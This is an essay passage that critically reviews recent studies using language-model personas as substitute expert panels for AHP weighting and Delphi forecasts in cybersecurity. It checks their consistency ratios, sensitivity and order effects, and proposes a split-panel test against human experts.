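Human experts are scarce and expensive, so several researchers have asked language models to make the comparisons. *Automating Cybersecurity Decision‑Making with AI and the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2025) gave GPT-4 seven expert personas and had them weigh defences for a company's data centre. Staff training received the highest weight (0.277), followed by intrusion detection (0.224). The combined answers had a consistency ratio (CR) of 0.016. The study concludes that such agents can emulate expert judgement at much lower cost.

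A low CR can't support that conclusion. Averaging several sets of answers tends to lower the CR because contradictions in one set can cancel those in another. If one persona's answer is twice as high as its other answers imply and another's is half as high, the average of the two contains no contradiction. The study's abstract reports no human panel, so the weights could be close to what security experts would choose or far from it.

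Kampourakis, Kavallieratos and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation*, used ChatGPT to weight ten criteria for cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where security staff practise. A single prompt told the model to act as a panel of four specialists, compare every pair of criteria and check that the consistency ratio (CR) was below 0.10. The ratio was 0.069. Because the prompt included the threshold, meeting it is weak evidence that the weights can be trusted. The model also produced one matrix for the whole panel, so nobody can measure how far the four simulated specialists disagreed.

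The result is sensitive to the weights. Realism and security together received 57%, and with these weights a range called PowerCyber beats one called ENIGMA. The paper reports scores of 3.28 for PowerCyber and 2.65 for ENIGMA, but its own weights and ratings give PowerCyber 3.09. With equal weights, ENIGMA wins by 2.9 to 2.4. It also wins if the combined weight of realism and security falls below about 45% and the other weights grow in proportion. Kampourakis and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis but don't report one for these two ranges. They do say that the weights are illustrative until human experts have tested them.

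One prompt in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) has a language model choose the criteria, compare them in pairs, then score and rank the options. Human panels could make such models easier to check by publishing each member's comparison matrix. The 38 academics and four chatbots in one study disagreed widely about regulation.

The best comparisons with humans from 2026 concern probabilities and quantities. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, ran panels of five personas on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both since overtaken by stronger models. They first asked the panels to estimate AI agents' success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks, where the answers were known. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents.

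Lorenz and Fritz then repeated a study in which two human panels had estimated how much AI would help people to write malware. The panels differed by 16.6 points on average, which is a sensible yardstick because nobody should expect a simulated panel to match human experts more closely than another human panel would. GPT-5.1's estimates were 5.0 points from the first human panel's, and Claude's were 12.8 points away.

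Agreement was worse for open-ended quantities and distant forecasts. Both models' median forecasts for sea level rise from melting ice by 2050 under high warming were about 65 mm, while the human median was 120 mm. The ransomware study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, found another weakness in simulated experts. Their answers implied that total risk sometimes falls as AI becomes able to solve harder tasks, while human experts' answers implied that it rises steadily.

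Giving one model different personas adds little variety to a simulated panel. In Lorenz and Fritz's test, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas had seen a summary of the panel's answers, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4. Seven GPT-4 personas are therefore much closer to one panellist answering seven times than to seven panellists, so a simulated panel should use several models from different developers.

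Accurate probabilities don't guarantee good weights, because weights also express values. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) tested weights directly, using Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models in the roles of hospital staff and patients. When the agents rated criteria from 1 to 9, their answers differed sensibly by role. Simple averaging kept these differences, but discussion between the agents could erase or even reverse them.

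Pairwise choices were much less reliable. The agents chose between two ways of running an emergency department, and their choices depended largely on which one came first in the prompt. The outcomes, waiting time and opening hours, helped to predict the choice beyond the order in only two of six combinations of model and role. Boresta and colleagues had no human panel either, and other models may do better, but it is easy to repeat the check by presenting each pair in both orders. If a model rates A three times as important as B when A comes first, and B three times as important as A when B comes first, the geometric mean of the two A-to-B ratios is 1, which indicates no preference.

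Experts on AI risk are divided about simulated panels. At a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), some participants worried about the lack of evidence for them, but there was also a strong wish to test them because human experts are so scarce. The paper recommends using simulated panels only within a structured process such as a Delphi study.

For now, the most convincing use of the models is to test a questionnaire before human experts see it. In the ransomware study, the models' estimates of ransom payments were far too low. Lorenz and Fritz read the models' written reasons and found that most of the personas had multiplied the typical payment by the 30% chance that a victim pays, though the question was only about the payment. Rewording the question brought GPT-5.1's estimates to within 6% of the human median.

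To test whether models can replace panellists, organisers could give both groups the same pairwise questionnaire, showing every pair in both orders, and keep each group from seeing the other's answers. They could then split the human panel into random halves many times and measure how far apart the two halves' weights usually are. If the models' weights are no further from the human panel's than the halves' weights usually are from each other, the models have reproduced the panel's opinion, including any mistakes the panel shares.
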